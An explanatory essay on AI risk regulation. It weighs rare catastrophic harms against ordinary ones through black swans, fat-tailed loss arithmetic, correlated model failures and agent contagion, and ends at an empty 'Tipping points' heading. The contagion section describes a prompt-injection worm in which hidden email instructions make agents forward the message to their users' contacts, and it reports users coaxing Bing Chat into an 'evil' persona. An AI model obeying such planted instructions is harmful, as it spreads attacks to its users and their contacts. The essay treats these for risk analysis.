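# Why AI Regulators Might Concentrate on Rare, Extreme Events

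## What the argument says

Many of the harms done by artificial intelligence (AI) are small and happen every day, such as a biased decision, a fraud, or a wrong answer that somebody acts on, but some possible harms would be enormous and may never happen. Some legal scholars and risk researchers argue that governments should give special weight to the rare, enormous harms, or even put them first, because a few extreme events may account for most of the damage AI ever does. The idea comes from the study of financial crises, pandemics and climate change, and lawyers began to apply it to AI in the early 2020s.

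Suppose an agency must choose between two problems because its ten specialists are too few to handle both properly. The first is a bank's loan-screening model that wrongly turns down creditworthy people every working day. The second is that attackers might one day use an AI system to help them sabotage air traffic control and kill several thousand people, though nobody may ever try.

Such comparisons usually use expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm times its probability, summed over all harms. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank wrongly refuses loans to 20,000 people a year and each loses $1,000. That harm is almost certain and totals $20 million a year. Suppose also that the attack would kill 4,000 people, the agency counts each death as a loss of $10 million, and the chance of an attack in any one year is 1 in 1,000. The attack would do $40 billion of harm,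 so its expected harm is $40 million a year, twice that of the loan refusals. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm falls to $4 million and the loan refusals come first. Nobody knows the real chance, and much of the dispute comes from that uncertainty.

The wrongly refused loans are ordinary harm, which is small or moderate per event and frequent enough to be counted. Catastrophic harm comes from a single event or chain of linked events and causes mass deaths or very large economic loss. Writers set the threshold at different levels. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a five-step scale and kept the top step for outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) uses "catastrophic"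 for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. An attack that killed 4,000 people would meet neither threshold, though some statutes set far lower ones.

The word "incremental" has two meanings here. It can mean small harms that arrive steadily, like each day's refused loans, or a small change in the level of a risk. "Ordinary harm" is a clearer name for the first, and "incremental risk change" for the second. For example, if a new model makes the attack slightly easier, its yearly chance might go from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. Nobody would see anything happen, but on the figures above the expected harm would rise by $4 million a year. Ranking extreme events first means ranking ordinary harm lower, but it gives no reason to ignore incremental risk changes, since a series of them can make a catastrophe likely.

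### Five premises and a conclusion

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI harms are fat-tailed: very large losses are far likelier than under a bell curve, so a few events can dominate the total.
2. So most of the expected harm from AI lies in rare, extreme events.
3. Courts, markets and insurers deal with ordinary harm better than with extreme harm.
4. Regulators can reduce extreme harm even when they cannot predict it.
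5. Regulators should put their effort where it prevents the most harm.

Therefore regulators should give priority to the tail, meaning the rare and extreme events.

Whether AI harms have a fat tail is a question of fact, and one reason to think they do is theoretical. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) models a system close to a critical threshold, where random fluctuations can tip it into a sudden, large change. The paper works out the conditions under which such jumps are associated with fat-tailed damage, but it does not establish how often real AI systems meet them.

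*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses an invented fire insurer to show what would follow if the tail were fat enough. The company pays claims of about $5 million roughly once a year, $25 million roughly once a decade, and more at longer intervals. Fires of different sizes tend to have different causes. The company fixes each problem as it comes up and within a few decades has eliminated 95% of the fires. Its expected profit is still negative infinity, as it was at the start, because the loss that mattered was always in the giant fires, which it had done nothing to prevent. It has also lost the mid-sized fires that served as warnings. The infinity is specific to the example, since a real insurer can't lose more than it owns. A fat tail makes it possible, but not certain, that rare events account for most of the expected harm. The "so" in the list above therefore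 holds only if the tail is fat enough.

The arithmetic leaves out the role of courts, markets and insurers. A refused borrower can complain, sue or try another bank, and the first bank can afford to compensate them for its mistake. After an attack that kills thousands, there may not be enough money for compensation, which would not undo the loss anyway. So even if the two expected harms were equal, the ten specialists might achieve more by working to prevent the attack, because other institutions already deal with some of the harm from lending mistakes.

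The argument works only if regulators can make the attack less likely or limit its damage, however much of the expected harm comes from it. Supporters reply that regulators have handled uncertain risks before, and a contributor to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, accuses sceptics of neglecting that history.

Putting effort where it prevents the most harm seems like common sense, and official guidance offers a similar rule. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it. The two rules differ when an agency has no means of lowering a huge risk but could halve a modest one in a year with two inspectors.

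### Taleb and the cockpit doors

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, largely popularized the idea that extremes dominate through his book *The Black Swan*, which sold more than three million copies. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) uses the name for an event that has great impact, that nobody expected, and that people find easy to explain afterwards. Taleb thinks a few such events explain almost everything in history, while the ordinary events that fill the newspapers matter less and less. Examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the spread of the internet and the stock market crash of 1987. Because nobody can predict the next black swan, Taleb argues that we should accept that they happen and become robust to them.

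The same prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, contains a thought experiment in which a legislator forces every airline to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors. The law takes effect on 10 September 2001, and the attacks of the next day never happen. Airlines resent the cost, pilots resent the nuisance, and voters may well remove the legislator for wasting money, because nobody knows that the doors prevented a disaster. Phillips-Robins similarly explains that governments neglect such risks partly because voters do not reward politicians for spending money now to prevent a disaster fifty years away. People also tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have never lived through, and whoever pays for prevention receives only part of the benefit.

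The story of the imaginary legislator is convincing about political incentives. It is weaker than it looks as evidence that regulators can reduce harm they cannot predict, because the legislator has picked exactly the measure that would have worked. Precautions can also target the wrong threat. Taleb himself discusses the Maginot Line, which France built along the route of the previous German invasion and Hitler went around.

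### Kolt's "algorithmic preparedness"

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt 2024), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, applied the idea to AI law. Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses the term for large-scale harms to society from unsafe AI, and compares them with the 2008 recession, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He concedes in a footnote that Taleb objects to calling the pandemic a black swan. In the article's most vivid case, which resembles the attack described above, malicious actors exploit a weakness in AI systems that control aviation infrastructure. They carry out an attack on the scale of 9/11 or worse, which then sets off a geopolitical conflict. Prevention is the only adequate response because no payment could make up for that harm.

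Kolt gives two main reasons why developers would not prevent extreme events themselves, the first of which is competition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google and Meta rushed to catch up. A company that pauses for safety during such a race risks its reputation and revenue. Cautious firms fall behind, and those most willing to take risks end up leading. Kolt reports that only about 2% of the papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety.

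The second reason is that the harm falls on other people. Kolt's example is a tool that writes computer code containing security holes. The programmers who use the tool suffer a little, but the heaviest losses fall on the people who use the finished software, most of whom have never heard of the tool. They would struggle to prove that its developer was at fault. Each has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and the total may exceed what any single company or insurer could pay. Only the last obstacle is specific to extreme harm. Difficulty proving fault and small, scattered losses are also problems with ordinary harm, so this reason supports regulating AI in general at least as much as it supports concentrating on rare, extreme events.

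Kolt then examines the proposals of the time. In the EU these were the draft AI Act and AI Liability Directive, and in the United States they were mainly voluntary documents. One was a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and another was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published. Kolt finds three gaps in these proposals.

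One gap concerns general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on. A single defect can spread to all of those products. None of the major US proposals mentioned such systems, and under the draft AI Act a provider could escape the duties for high-risk systems by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions. Misuse is another gap. Researchers had adapted a drug-discovery model and obtained designs for 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours, yet the draft Act referred to malicious use in only two places across 85 operative provisions. The remaining gap is damage to institutions, for instance when recommendation algorithms push users towards more extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. Kolt objects that the proposals mostly protect individuals and leave institutions out. "Black swan" is a poor label for this kind of damage,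 which builds up slowly and may never produce a single decisive event. These criticisms apply to drafts, and the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 does impose duties on providers of general-purpose models.

Kolt's remedy is "algorithmic preparedness", a set of five principles for designing regulation. The goal is for governments to anticipate large-scale harm, because early action is cheaper, keeps other choices open, and may be the only useful action where the harm is irreversible. The obstacle is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. Nobody can foresee a technology's social effects while the technology is young, and by the time the effects are plain, it has become too entrenched to control easily. Kolt's answer is for governments to get better information, which they could do by measuring the capabilities of leading systems, requiring developers to report the results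 of their own audits, and protecting and paying whistleblowers.

Diversification, scalability and experimentation are about how to regulate. Regulators should combine measures that are unlikely to fail together. For example, chip makers and cloud providers might vet their customers, developers might pay a safety tax or receive a subsidy, and private auditors might compete to inspect them. The measures also have to keep working as AI systems multiply. The draft AI Act and the Bill of Rights both relied on human oversight, but Kolt doubts that it can keep up and would rather invest in automated auditing. Governments should also run experiments on their own rules. In Kolt's example, policymakers pay bounties to people who find vulnerabilities in high-risk AI systems, randomly assign the bounty hunters to different rewards, and later plant vulnerabilities to see whether anyone catches them. None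 of this requires knowing what the catastrophe will be, so it is better support than the cockpit doors for the claim that regulators can reduce harm they cannot predict. But these measures would work just as well against more ordinary harms, such as biased lending.

The last principle, recalibrating risk, is that cost-benefit analysis should give more weight to worst-case outcomes. Kolt rejects the precautionary principle, at least when it means putting safety above all else, because holding back a technology also has downsides, including lost progress on safety. The alternative is maximin, under which regulators choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on whom Kolt relies, thinks maximin is generally a poor guide to policy but useful under Knightian uncertainty, where regulators know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

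This fits awkwardly with the five premises, because calculating expected harm requires probabilities and maximin is a rule for cases where there are none. Anyone who claims both that most expected harm lies in the tail and that the tail has no knowable probabilities needs to explain how both can be true.

### A weak and a strong version

In the weak version of the argument, Kolt asks for attention to extreme harm in addition to present harm. Kolt accepts at the outset that policymakers must deal with fairness, privacy and accountability, and says AI governance should aim, "among other things", to anticipate large-scale harm. Hendrycks takes the same position in *Safety Engineering*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, where he includes improbable, high-impact events among the things that any competent risk manager considers. Phillips-Robins would have US agencies report every year on the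 catastrophic risks in their field, and would stop them from dismissing a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. An agency could do all this and still continue its existing work.

The strong version puts rare, extreme events first. If the loans and the attack both need the same ten specialists, the regulator assigns them to the attack. Kolt comes close to saying this once, at the end of the discussion of cost-benefit analysis, where protecting society from algorithmic black swans becomes "the overarching priority". But Kolt never defends a ranking, and the weak version is the fairer reading.

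The weak version requires only that extreme harm from AI is possible, that agencies neglect it, and that they could do something useful about it at a reasonable cost. Even this version has opponents. The contributor to Lawfare was answering several prominent commentators, including the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, who want policymakers to set catastrophic AI risks aside because they are so uncertain. The strong version needs all five premises and a tail fat enough to outweigh the ordinary harm that people already suffer. An agency that accepted the weak version might move two of its ten specialists from the loans to the attack. To move eight, it would have to show that the borrowers could manage with the courts and the two remaining specialists.

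## Black swans and fat tails

The argument's first premise is about fat tails, but writers often discuss it in terms of Taleb's "black swan", as if the two were the same. The medical commentary *Black swans and fat tails* (2022), for example, describes black swans as the extremes of a fat-tailed distribution. The ideas overlap, but whether an event is a black swan depends on what people expected, while whether a tail is fat depends on how often very large losses occur compared with small ones. Learning about a danger can therefore stop it from being a black swan without making it less likely.

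A black swan can occur without a fat tail. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) describes a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each day the turkey grows more confident that people care about its welfare, and on day 1,001 it is slaughtered. The slaughter is a black swan for the turkey, which did not expect it, but not for the farmer. There is no fat tail, because each turkey loses only one life and no slaughter is a thousand times bigger than another.

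Earthquakes, by contrast, have a fat tail, since most do little harm and a few flatten cities. But Californians know that a very large one will probably come, even if they don't know when. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks therefore calls such an earthquake a tail event, meaning a rare event of great impact, but not a black swan. He defines black swans as tail events that most people failed to see coming. The turkey example, which he also uses, fits this scheme badly because he says that thin-tailed distributions have no tail events.

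### Taleb's fourth quadrant

*The Fourth Quadrant* sorts decisions by what they depend on and by the kind of randomness involved. Some decisions depend only on whether something is true, such as whether a bank broke the law when it refused a loan, while others also depend on how much harm or benefit follows. Taleb calls the two kinds of randomness Mediocristan and Extremistan. Weight belongs to Mediocristan because adding the heaviest person on the planet to a group of 1,000 people would barely change their total weight. Wealth belongs to Extremistan, since the group's total wealth would jump enormously if Bill Gates joined.

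The fourth quadrant contains decisions where the size of the outcome matters and outcomes come from Extremistan. Taleb thinks statistics works well for most other decisions but that nobody should rely on it here. One of his examples is a portfolio of financial contracts tied to British interest rates. Close to 99% of its variation over twenty years came on a single day, when the European Monetary System collapsed. Anyone who had studied the portfolio up to the day before would have seen almost none of that variation.

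Fat tails help to produce black swans because the events that matter most are missing from most records, so they surprise even careful observers. Observers may also foresee an event but misjudge its size. Taleb says many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude.

Taleb also puts anything whose distribution he doesn't know into Extremistan, "for the sake of decision making". That may be prudent, but it means AI might be placed in the fourth quadrant only because we know too little about it. The first premise needs evidence that AI harms have a fat tail, and this placement doesn't provide any.

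### Would an AI catastrophe be a black swan?

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, has tried to make the term precise enough for risk analysts to use. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to somebody's knowledge or beliefs. He distinguishes three types, which the attack on air traffic control can illustrate:

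- **Unknown unknowns:** nobody anywhere has thought of such an attack.
- **Unknown knowns:** the agency hasn't thought of it, but somebody else has.
- **Events judged negligible:** the agency has the attack on its list but considers it so unlikely that it does nothing.

An AI catastrophe that researchers publicly predict cannot be an unknown unknown. Kolt's aviation attack appeared in a law review, and the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated AI risks on a scale that included catastrophe. Such a disaster could still be a black swan for a minister who had read none of this, or for a developer who had read it and dismissed it, but not for the researchers who gave the warning. "Grey swan", a rare event of great impact that some people did foresee, is a better description. Taleb uses the term more narrowly. In a passage that GARP, an association of risk professionals, quotes, he applies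 it to extreme events that people can model, and few of the AI disasters that worry researchers would meet that condition.

Hendrycks reaches a different answer because his definition is looser. He counts an event as a black swan if most people could not have predicted it, so the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 qualify, although some financiers and many epidemiologists gave warnings. One of his AI examples is a "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate a conflict before people can intervene. Some researchers know about this danger, but he says a flash war today would be a black swan because society at large is not aware of it. On this definition, a few months of newspaper coverage could make the flash war a grey swan without reducing the danger.

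Kolt conceded that Taleb does not consider the pandemic a black swan. *The black swan paradox*, an article about the dispute, quotes him calling COVID-19 "wholly predictable". The article notes the irony that Taleb lists looking predictable afterwards as a mark of a black swan. It also raises the question of what counts as "the event", since people might foresee an outbreak but not its global effects. The same question arises for AI. Even if thousands of researchers expect some kind of catastrophe, they could all be wrong about which system causes it, how it spreads and how many people it harms. Those details would then be a black swan, even though the catastrophe in general was a grey one.

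Animal metaphors for extreme events now include the "dragon-king", an event that stands out even among other extremes. In *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans and related concepts*, Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021) say the relationship between these metaphors is still unclear despite considerable research.

The choice of word also affects blame. According to AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell reserves "black swan" for events that nobody could imagine because nothing like them had ever happened. She complains that governments and companies use the term too freely after a disaster, as an excuse for poor planning. Thekdi and Aven (2023), in *Risk science applied to major risk events in history*, likewise suggest that people could have foreseen many of the events now called black swans. They are judging with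 hindsight, which makes events look easier to foresee than they were. Still, an AI developer whose system contributed to an attack like Kolt's would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Forecasting or general robustness

A regulator can forecast a grey swan and write targeted rules for it. An agency that has read about the attack on air traffic control can hire testers to attempt it, make suppliers fix the weaknesses the testers find, and watch for signs that somebody is preparing a real one. But as Hendrycks points out, we can't put specific defences in place against an event whose form we don't know. He says organisations must instead "plan to plan", for example by settling in advance who will meet in an emergency and how they will decide what to do.

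The other option is to make the whole system harder to break. Taleb recommends redundancy, meaning spare capacity that looks wasteful in normal times. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its usual volume of transactions, and Taleb asks whether 29 times would have brought the system down. He thinks companies that cut every expense they can have no margin for such days. In air traffic control, redundancy might mean a second radar system and enough trained staff to guide aircraft without the software. These would help after an attack, a storm or an ordinary bug, so the agency could justify them without naming a particular catastrophe.

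The two approaches work together because regulators can turn some black swans into grey ones. Hendrycks suggests horizon scanning, a systematic search for future threats, and red teaming, in which people try to think of every way to misuse or sabotage a system. Regulators can write targeted rules for the threats found this way, but must rely on general robustness for the rest.

Taleb is an awkward source to cite in favor of giving this work to a central agency. In 2011 he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that nobody can measure financial black swans in a predictive way. His *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office of Financial Research* argued that the financial system should become robust "organically, not through centralized risk management". Kolt, by contrast, wants governments to anticipate large-scale harm. Taleb's objection is stronger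 against an office that claims to calculate the odds than against an agency that looks for a known kind of attack and fixes the weakness, which doesn't require knowing the odds.

### The arithmetic of a fat tail

A fat tail, unlike a black swan, has a mathematical definition that does not depend on what anybody believes. The simplest version is a power law, also known as a Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x above m

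The left-hand side is the probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x. The smallest loss that counts is m. The tail exponent, α, determines how fast the probability falls as x grows, and a smaller α means a fatter tail.

Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million. If α is 2, a loss has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding $10 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding $100 million. If α is 1.1, those chances are about 1 in 13 and 1 in 158. Only the largest real losses need to follow this formula. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, call a quantity fat-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls like a power law once x is large. They use ξ, which equals 1/α, so a larger ξ means a fatter tail.

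Losses that follow a power law have no typical large size. The average of all losses above a threshold is the threshold times α/(α − 1), so when α is 2 it is always twice the threshold. Taleb illustrates this with wars. If a war kills more than 5 million people, we should expect it to kill about 10 million or more, and if it kills more than 500 million, we should expect a billion or more. With human lifespans, by contrast, the expected remaining years shrink with age. A newborn girl in a rich country can expect to live 79 years, a 79-year-old woman about ten more, and a 90-year-old woman fewer than five.

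The average loss is mα/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. When α is exactly 1, losses between $10 million and $100 million are ten times rarer than losses between $1 million and $10 million, but ten times larger, so the two ranges add the same amount to the average. Every later tenfold range adds that amount again, so the total grows without limit. When α is greater than 1, each range adds only a fixed fraction of what the previous one added, and the total converges.

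Variance measures how widely losses spread around their average. It uses squared distances, which give large losses extra weight, so it is finite only if α is greater than 2. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) states the general rule that when each loss is raised to the power p, the average exists only if α is greater than p.

The second premise says that most of the expected harm lies in rare, extreme events, and the formula shows when that would be true. Take α = 2 and a minimum of $1 million again. The largest 1% of losses are those above $10 million, and they average $20 million. The average of all losses is $2 million. So one event in a hundred is ten times the average size, and together these events make up 10% of the total. For any α above 1, the share of the largest 1% is

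0.01^(1 − 1/α)

The integral behind this formula also appears in research on inequality, including *Efficient Minimum Distance Estimation of Pareto Exponent from Top Income Shares* (2019), which puts the exponent for American incomes at around 1.5.

An exponential distribution is a useful comparison because its tail is thin. Its largest 1% of losses are those above 4.6 times the mean loss (4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100). On average, they exceed that threshold by an amount equal to the mean, so their average size is 5.6 times the mean and they make up 5.6% of total losses.

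| Distribution of losses | Average loss, if the minimum is $1 million | Variance | Share of the total from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.1 | $11 million | infinite | 66% |
| Power law, α = 1.16 | $7.2 million | infinite | 53% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | $3 million | infinite | 22% |
| Power law, α = 2 | $2 million | infinite | 10% |
| Power law, α = 3 | $1.5 million | finite | 4.6% |
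| Exponential, starting from zero | any | finite | 5.6% |

The row for α = 1.16 is the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land. At α = 3 the tail is still fat by the mathematical definition, but the largest 1% of events account for a smaller share of the total than under the exponential distribution. The second premise therefore requires a very fat tail, because the largest 1% of events cause more than half of the harm only if α is below about 1.18.

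Estimating α that precisely is very hard, even with plentiful data. Taleb made more than 40,000 estimates of the exponent from samples of economic data and found a typical error of more than 1, the difference between an α of 2 and an α of 3. In the table, raising α from 1.1 to 1.5 cuts the top share from 66% to 22%. Nobody has nearly as much data on AI harms as Taleb had for his estimates.

### Why past averages are usually too low

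Suppose a regulator has records of 50 losses from a power law with α = 1.1 and a minimum of $1 million. The true average is $11 million, and about two-thirds of it comes from the largest 1% of losses. There is a 60% chance that none of the 50 belongs to that top 1%. If none does, the expected average of the records is only about $3.8 million, roughly a third of the true figure.

Most records of past losses would give a regulator too low an average, but a few would include one gigantic loss and give an average that is far too high. These errors cancel out across all possible records, so averaging past losses is statistically unbiased. But a regulator has only one record to work from, so its estimate will probably be too low.

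Estimates of how much the largest events contribute are also too low. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) uses the 80/20 rule as an example. Applied repeatedly, the rule gives the richest 1% about 53% of the wealth, but if that figure was measured from a sample, the true share was probably closer to 70%. The bias gets worse as the tail gets fatter, and for very fat tails it remains significant even in very large samples.

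Cirillo and Taleb object to comparing deaths from pandemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. Last year's ladder deaths are a good guide to next year's, but a year without a pandemic is almost no evidence about the average number of pandemic deaths. Similarly, an agency that compared last year's refused loans with last year's AI catastrophes would have a good estimate of loan refusals but almost no information about the average harm from catastrophes. This doesn't show that the average harm is large, since we would also see a year without a catastrophe if catastrophes were impossible.

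### Losses with a ceiling

Real losses cannot have an infinite average, because no disaster can kill more people than there are or destroy more wealth than the world has. This ceiling makes both the average and the variance finite, so a power law cannot hold exactly for arbitrarily large losses.

Cirillo and Taleb accept this and build the ceiling into their method. In their work on pandemics, the ceiling is the world's population in 2020, 7.7 billion. They put each death toll through a formula that hardly changes small numbers but stretches those near the ceiling. A toll of 150 million becomes about 151.5 million, 3.85 billion (half of humanity) becomes about 5.3 billion, and the death of everybody would become infinity. Because the stretched numbers have no ceiling, the researchers can fit a power law to their tail using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics the Dutch used to decide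 how high to build their dykes. They then convert the result back into real deaths to get an average they call the "shadow mean", because it is not immediately visible in the data.

They applied this to 72 epidemics and pandemics since 429 BC, each of which killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, but the largest events raised the average to 4.9 million. For outbreaks with more than about 200,000 deaths, the recorded average was 13.9 million and the shadow mean was 20.1 million. Their estimate of ξ was 1.62, equivalent to an α of about 0.62, which would mean an infinite average if there were no ceiling on deaths. However, the standard error was 0.52, so an α above 1 is within the usual margin of error.

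The evidence on wars is firmer. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 wars and mass killings from the past two thousand years, with deaths scaled to the modern population. The exponent was about 0.63, with a much smaller margin of error. For conflicts above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. Raising the ceiling on deaths from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million. The result still depends on assuming that the power law continues far beyond the known cases, since no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the people alive at the time.

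A simpler calculation shows how extreme losses can dominate even when there is a ceiling. Suppose losses have α = 1.1 and a minimum of $1 million, and any loss above $1 trillion is capped at that amount. The cap lowers the average from $11 million to $8.5 million, and the largest 1% of losses make up 56% of the total instead of 66%. With α = 0.9, the cap brings the average down from infinity to about $31 million, and the largest 1% make up about 80% of the total. Most of the harm remains in the tail in both cases because the ceiling is a million times the smallest loss.

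A low ceiling makes much more difference. If no loss could exceed $100 million, the largest 1% of losses would make up only 20% of the total at α = 1.1. So the objection holds for harms whose worst case is not very far above the ordinary one, such as the loss from a single refused loan. It also suggests that regulators could try to impose a ceiling. Taleb advises people in the fourth quadrant to try "clipping tails", or changing their exposure so that they can't suffer extreme losses. An aviation regulator might, for example, limit how many airports can depend on the same AI system. It could do this without knowing α or guessing how an attacker would get in.

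## How AI could produce rare, very large losses

AI could cause very large losses in several ways. If many airports depend on one AI system, a single fault could affect them all, and a limit on how many can depend on it guards against this. Harm can also spread from one system to the next, a small change can push a system past a tipping point, and attackers can search for the worst thing a system will do. Each of these can produce a fat tail, but only under certain conditions.

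### One fault in many systems

Suppose 1,000 banks screen loan applicants with 1,000 unrelated models. In any month some models make more mistakes than usual and others make fewer, so the national total hardly changes. If all the banks use the same model, their mistakes rise and fall together. This is called correlated failure, and a very weak link between the risks is enough to cause it.

Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, give a formula that they think belongs on the first page of every insurance textbook. Take two portfolios of N risks each, in which every pair of risks has the same correlation ρ (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect lockstep). The correlation between the two totals is

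Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If each risk has variance σ², the covariance of the two portfolios' totals is N²ρσ², because there are N² ways to pair a risk from one portfolio with a risk from the other. The variance of each total is Nσ² from the risks themselves plus N(N − 1)ρσ² from the pairs inside the portfolio. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the formula.

With ρ = 0.01, nobody looking at two of the risks would notice a relationship. Yet the correlation between the totals of two portfolios is 0.50 if each contains 100 risks and 0.91 if each contains 1,000. With 1,000 risks, each total is also harder to predict, since its standard deviation is 3.3 times what it would be if the risks were independent.

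Kousky and Cooke found the same pattern in American flood insurance claims. The average correlation between random pairs of counties was 0.04, and 91% of the correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average rose to 0.23 between sums of claims from 100 counties, and to 0.71 between sums from 500. The formula gives higher correlations for ρ = 0.04, probably because all risks in the formula are equally large, while a few badly flooded counties dominate the real sums.

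Correlation makes bad years worse, but it doesn't necessarily create a fat tail. If losses follow bell curves and have the simplest kind of correlation, their total follows a wider bell curve. Kousky and Cooke point out that such losses have no tail dependence, the tendency of extreme losses to happen together, which is the property that matters here. With other kinds of correlation, a weak tail dependence can grow as more risks are added up. *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence* (Cooke, Kousky and Joe, 2010) reports that this seems to happen with the flood claims.

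A shared cause can even produce a fat tail from losses that would otherwise have thin tails. Suppose each bank's losses follow an exponential distribution whose average depends on how serious the flaw in the shared model is, which nobody knows in advance. If the inverse of that average follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, each bank's losses follow a power law. The fat tail comes from the small chance that the flaw is enormous, so it requires that possible flaws range from trivial to ruinous. If the worst flaw could only make the model refuse every applicant for a day, there would be no fat tail.

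AI systems share components. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), more than 80% of deployments depend on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Researchers call this dependence algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the idea in 2021. Their result, as summarized in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), is that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each firm yet leave society worse off than if the firms had made less accurate, independent judgments.

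It is less clear how far shared components lead to shared mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same people. Results were mixed for systems adapted from the same underlying model, because much depended on how developers adapted it.

Using different companies' models may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The paper also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had chosen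 at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some of these were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cast doubt on such measurements, including those Garg had helped to make. Two models may fail the same question because it is hard. After the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to all the models would look like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation vanished, and it returned as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data cannot settle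 whether the models share blind spots or the questions are hard. An applicant whom every bank wrongly refuses is equally badly off either way, but more varied models would help only if the cause is a shared blind spot.

The clearest precedent for a shared fault is an ordinary software failure. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the failure to a bug in the program that checks updates, and says four earlier updates of the same type had worked as expected. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the effects were broad because many of CrowdStrike's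 customers run critical services.

### Harm that copies itself

CrowdStrike's update went from the company to its customers, so it could not crash more machines than the company served. A computer worm or a pathogen passes from victim to victim and has no such limit. Its spread depends on R, the average number of further victims that each victim infects. If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, and the twentieth round brings more than a million new cases.

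If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, which is 2 cases when R is 0.5 and 100 when R is 0.99. When R is close to 1, most outbreaks stop after a handful of cases, but a few grow very large. In the standard model, where each victim infects others independently, outbreak sizes at exactly R = 1 follow a power law with α = 0.5, a fatter tail than any in the table above. When R is well below 1, the tail is not fat, because outbreaks become exponentially rarer with size.

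AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision, for example by sending email, could spread harm from one to another. An attacker might hide instructions in an email telling any agent that reads it to forward the message to its user's contacts, whose own agents would then do the same. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an AI system treats somebody else's text as its user's instructions. Trout and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated contagious prompt injections, but that none has yet persisted or led to a major loss.

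They also describe a milder loop that began by accident in 2023. Users of Microsoft's Bing Chat coaxed it into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out in later conversations.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by Federal Reserve researchers in a personal capacity, models contagion among AI agents mathematically. In the model, as in an epidemic, contagion takes off above a threshold that depends on the network's layout. Dividing the network into separate segments helps, but it may not be enough if a compromised agent can also persuade others to cooperate, because persuasion can travel by a route that the technical barriers don't cover. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show whether real networks of agents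 are near the threshold.

Somebody could also use AI to help make a pathogen, which would then spread from person to person without any further use of AI. Cirillo and Taleb's data suggest that harm from pandemics already has a fat tail. AI would add to this harm if it made deliberate releases more likely, even if nothing about the AI system itself was unusual.

### Tipping points

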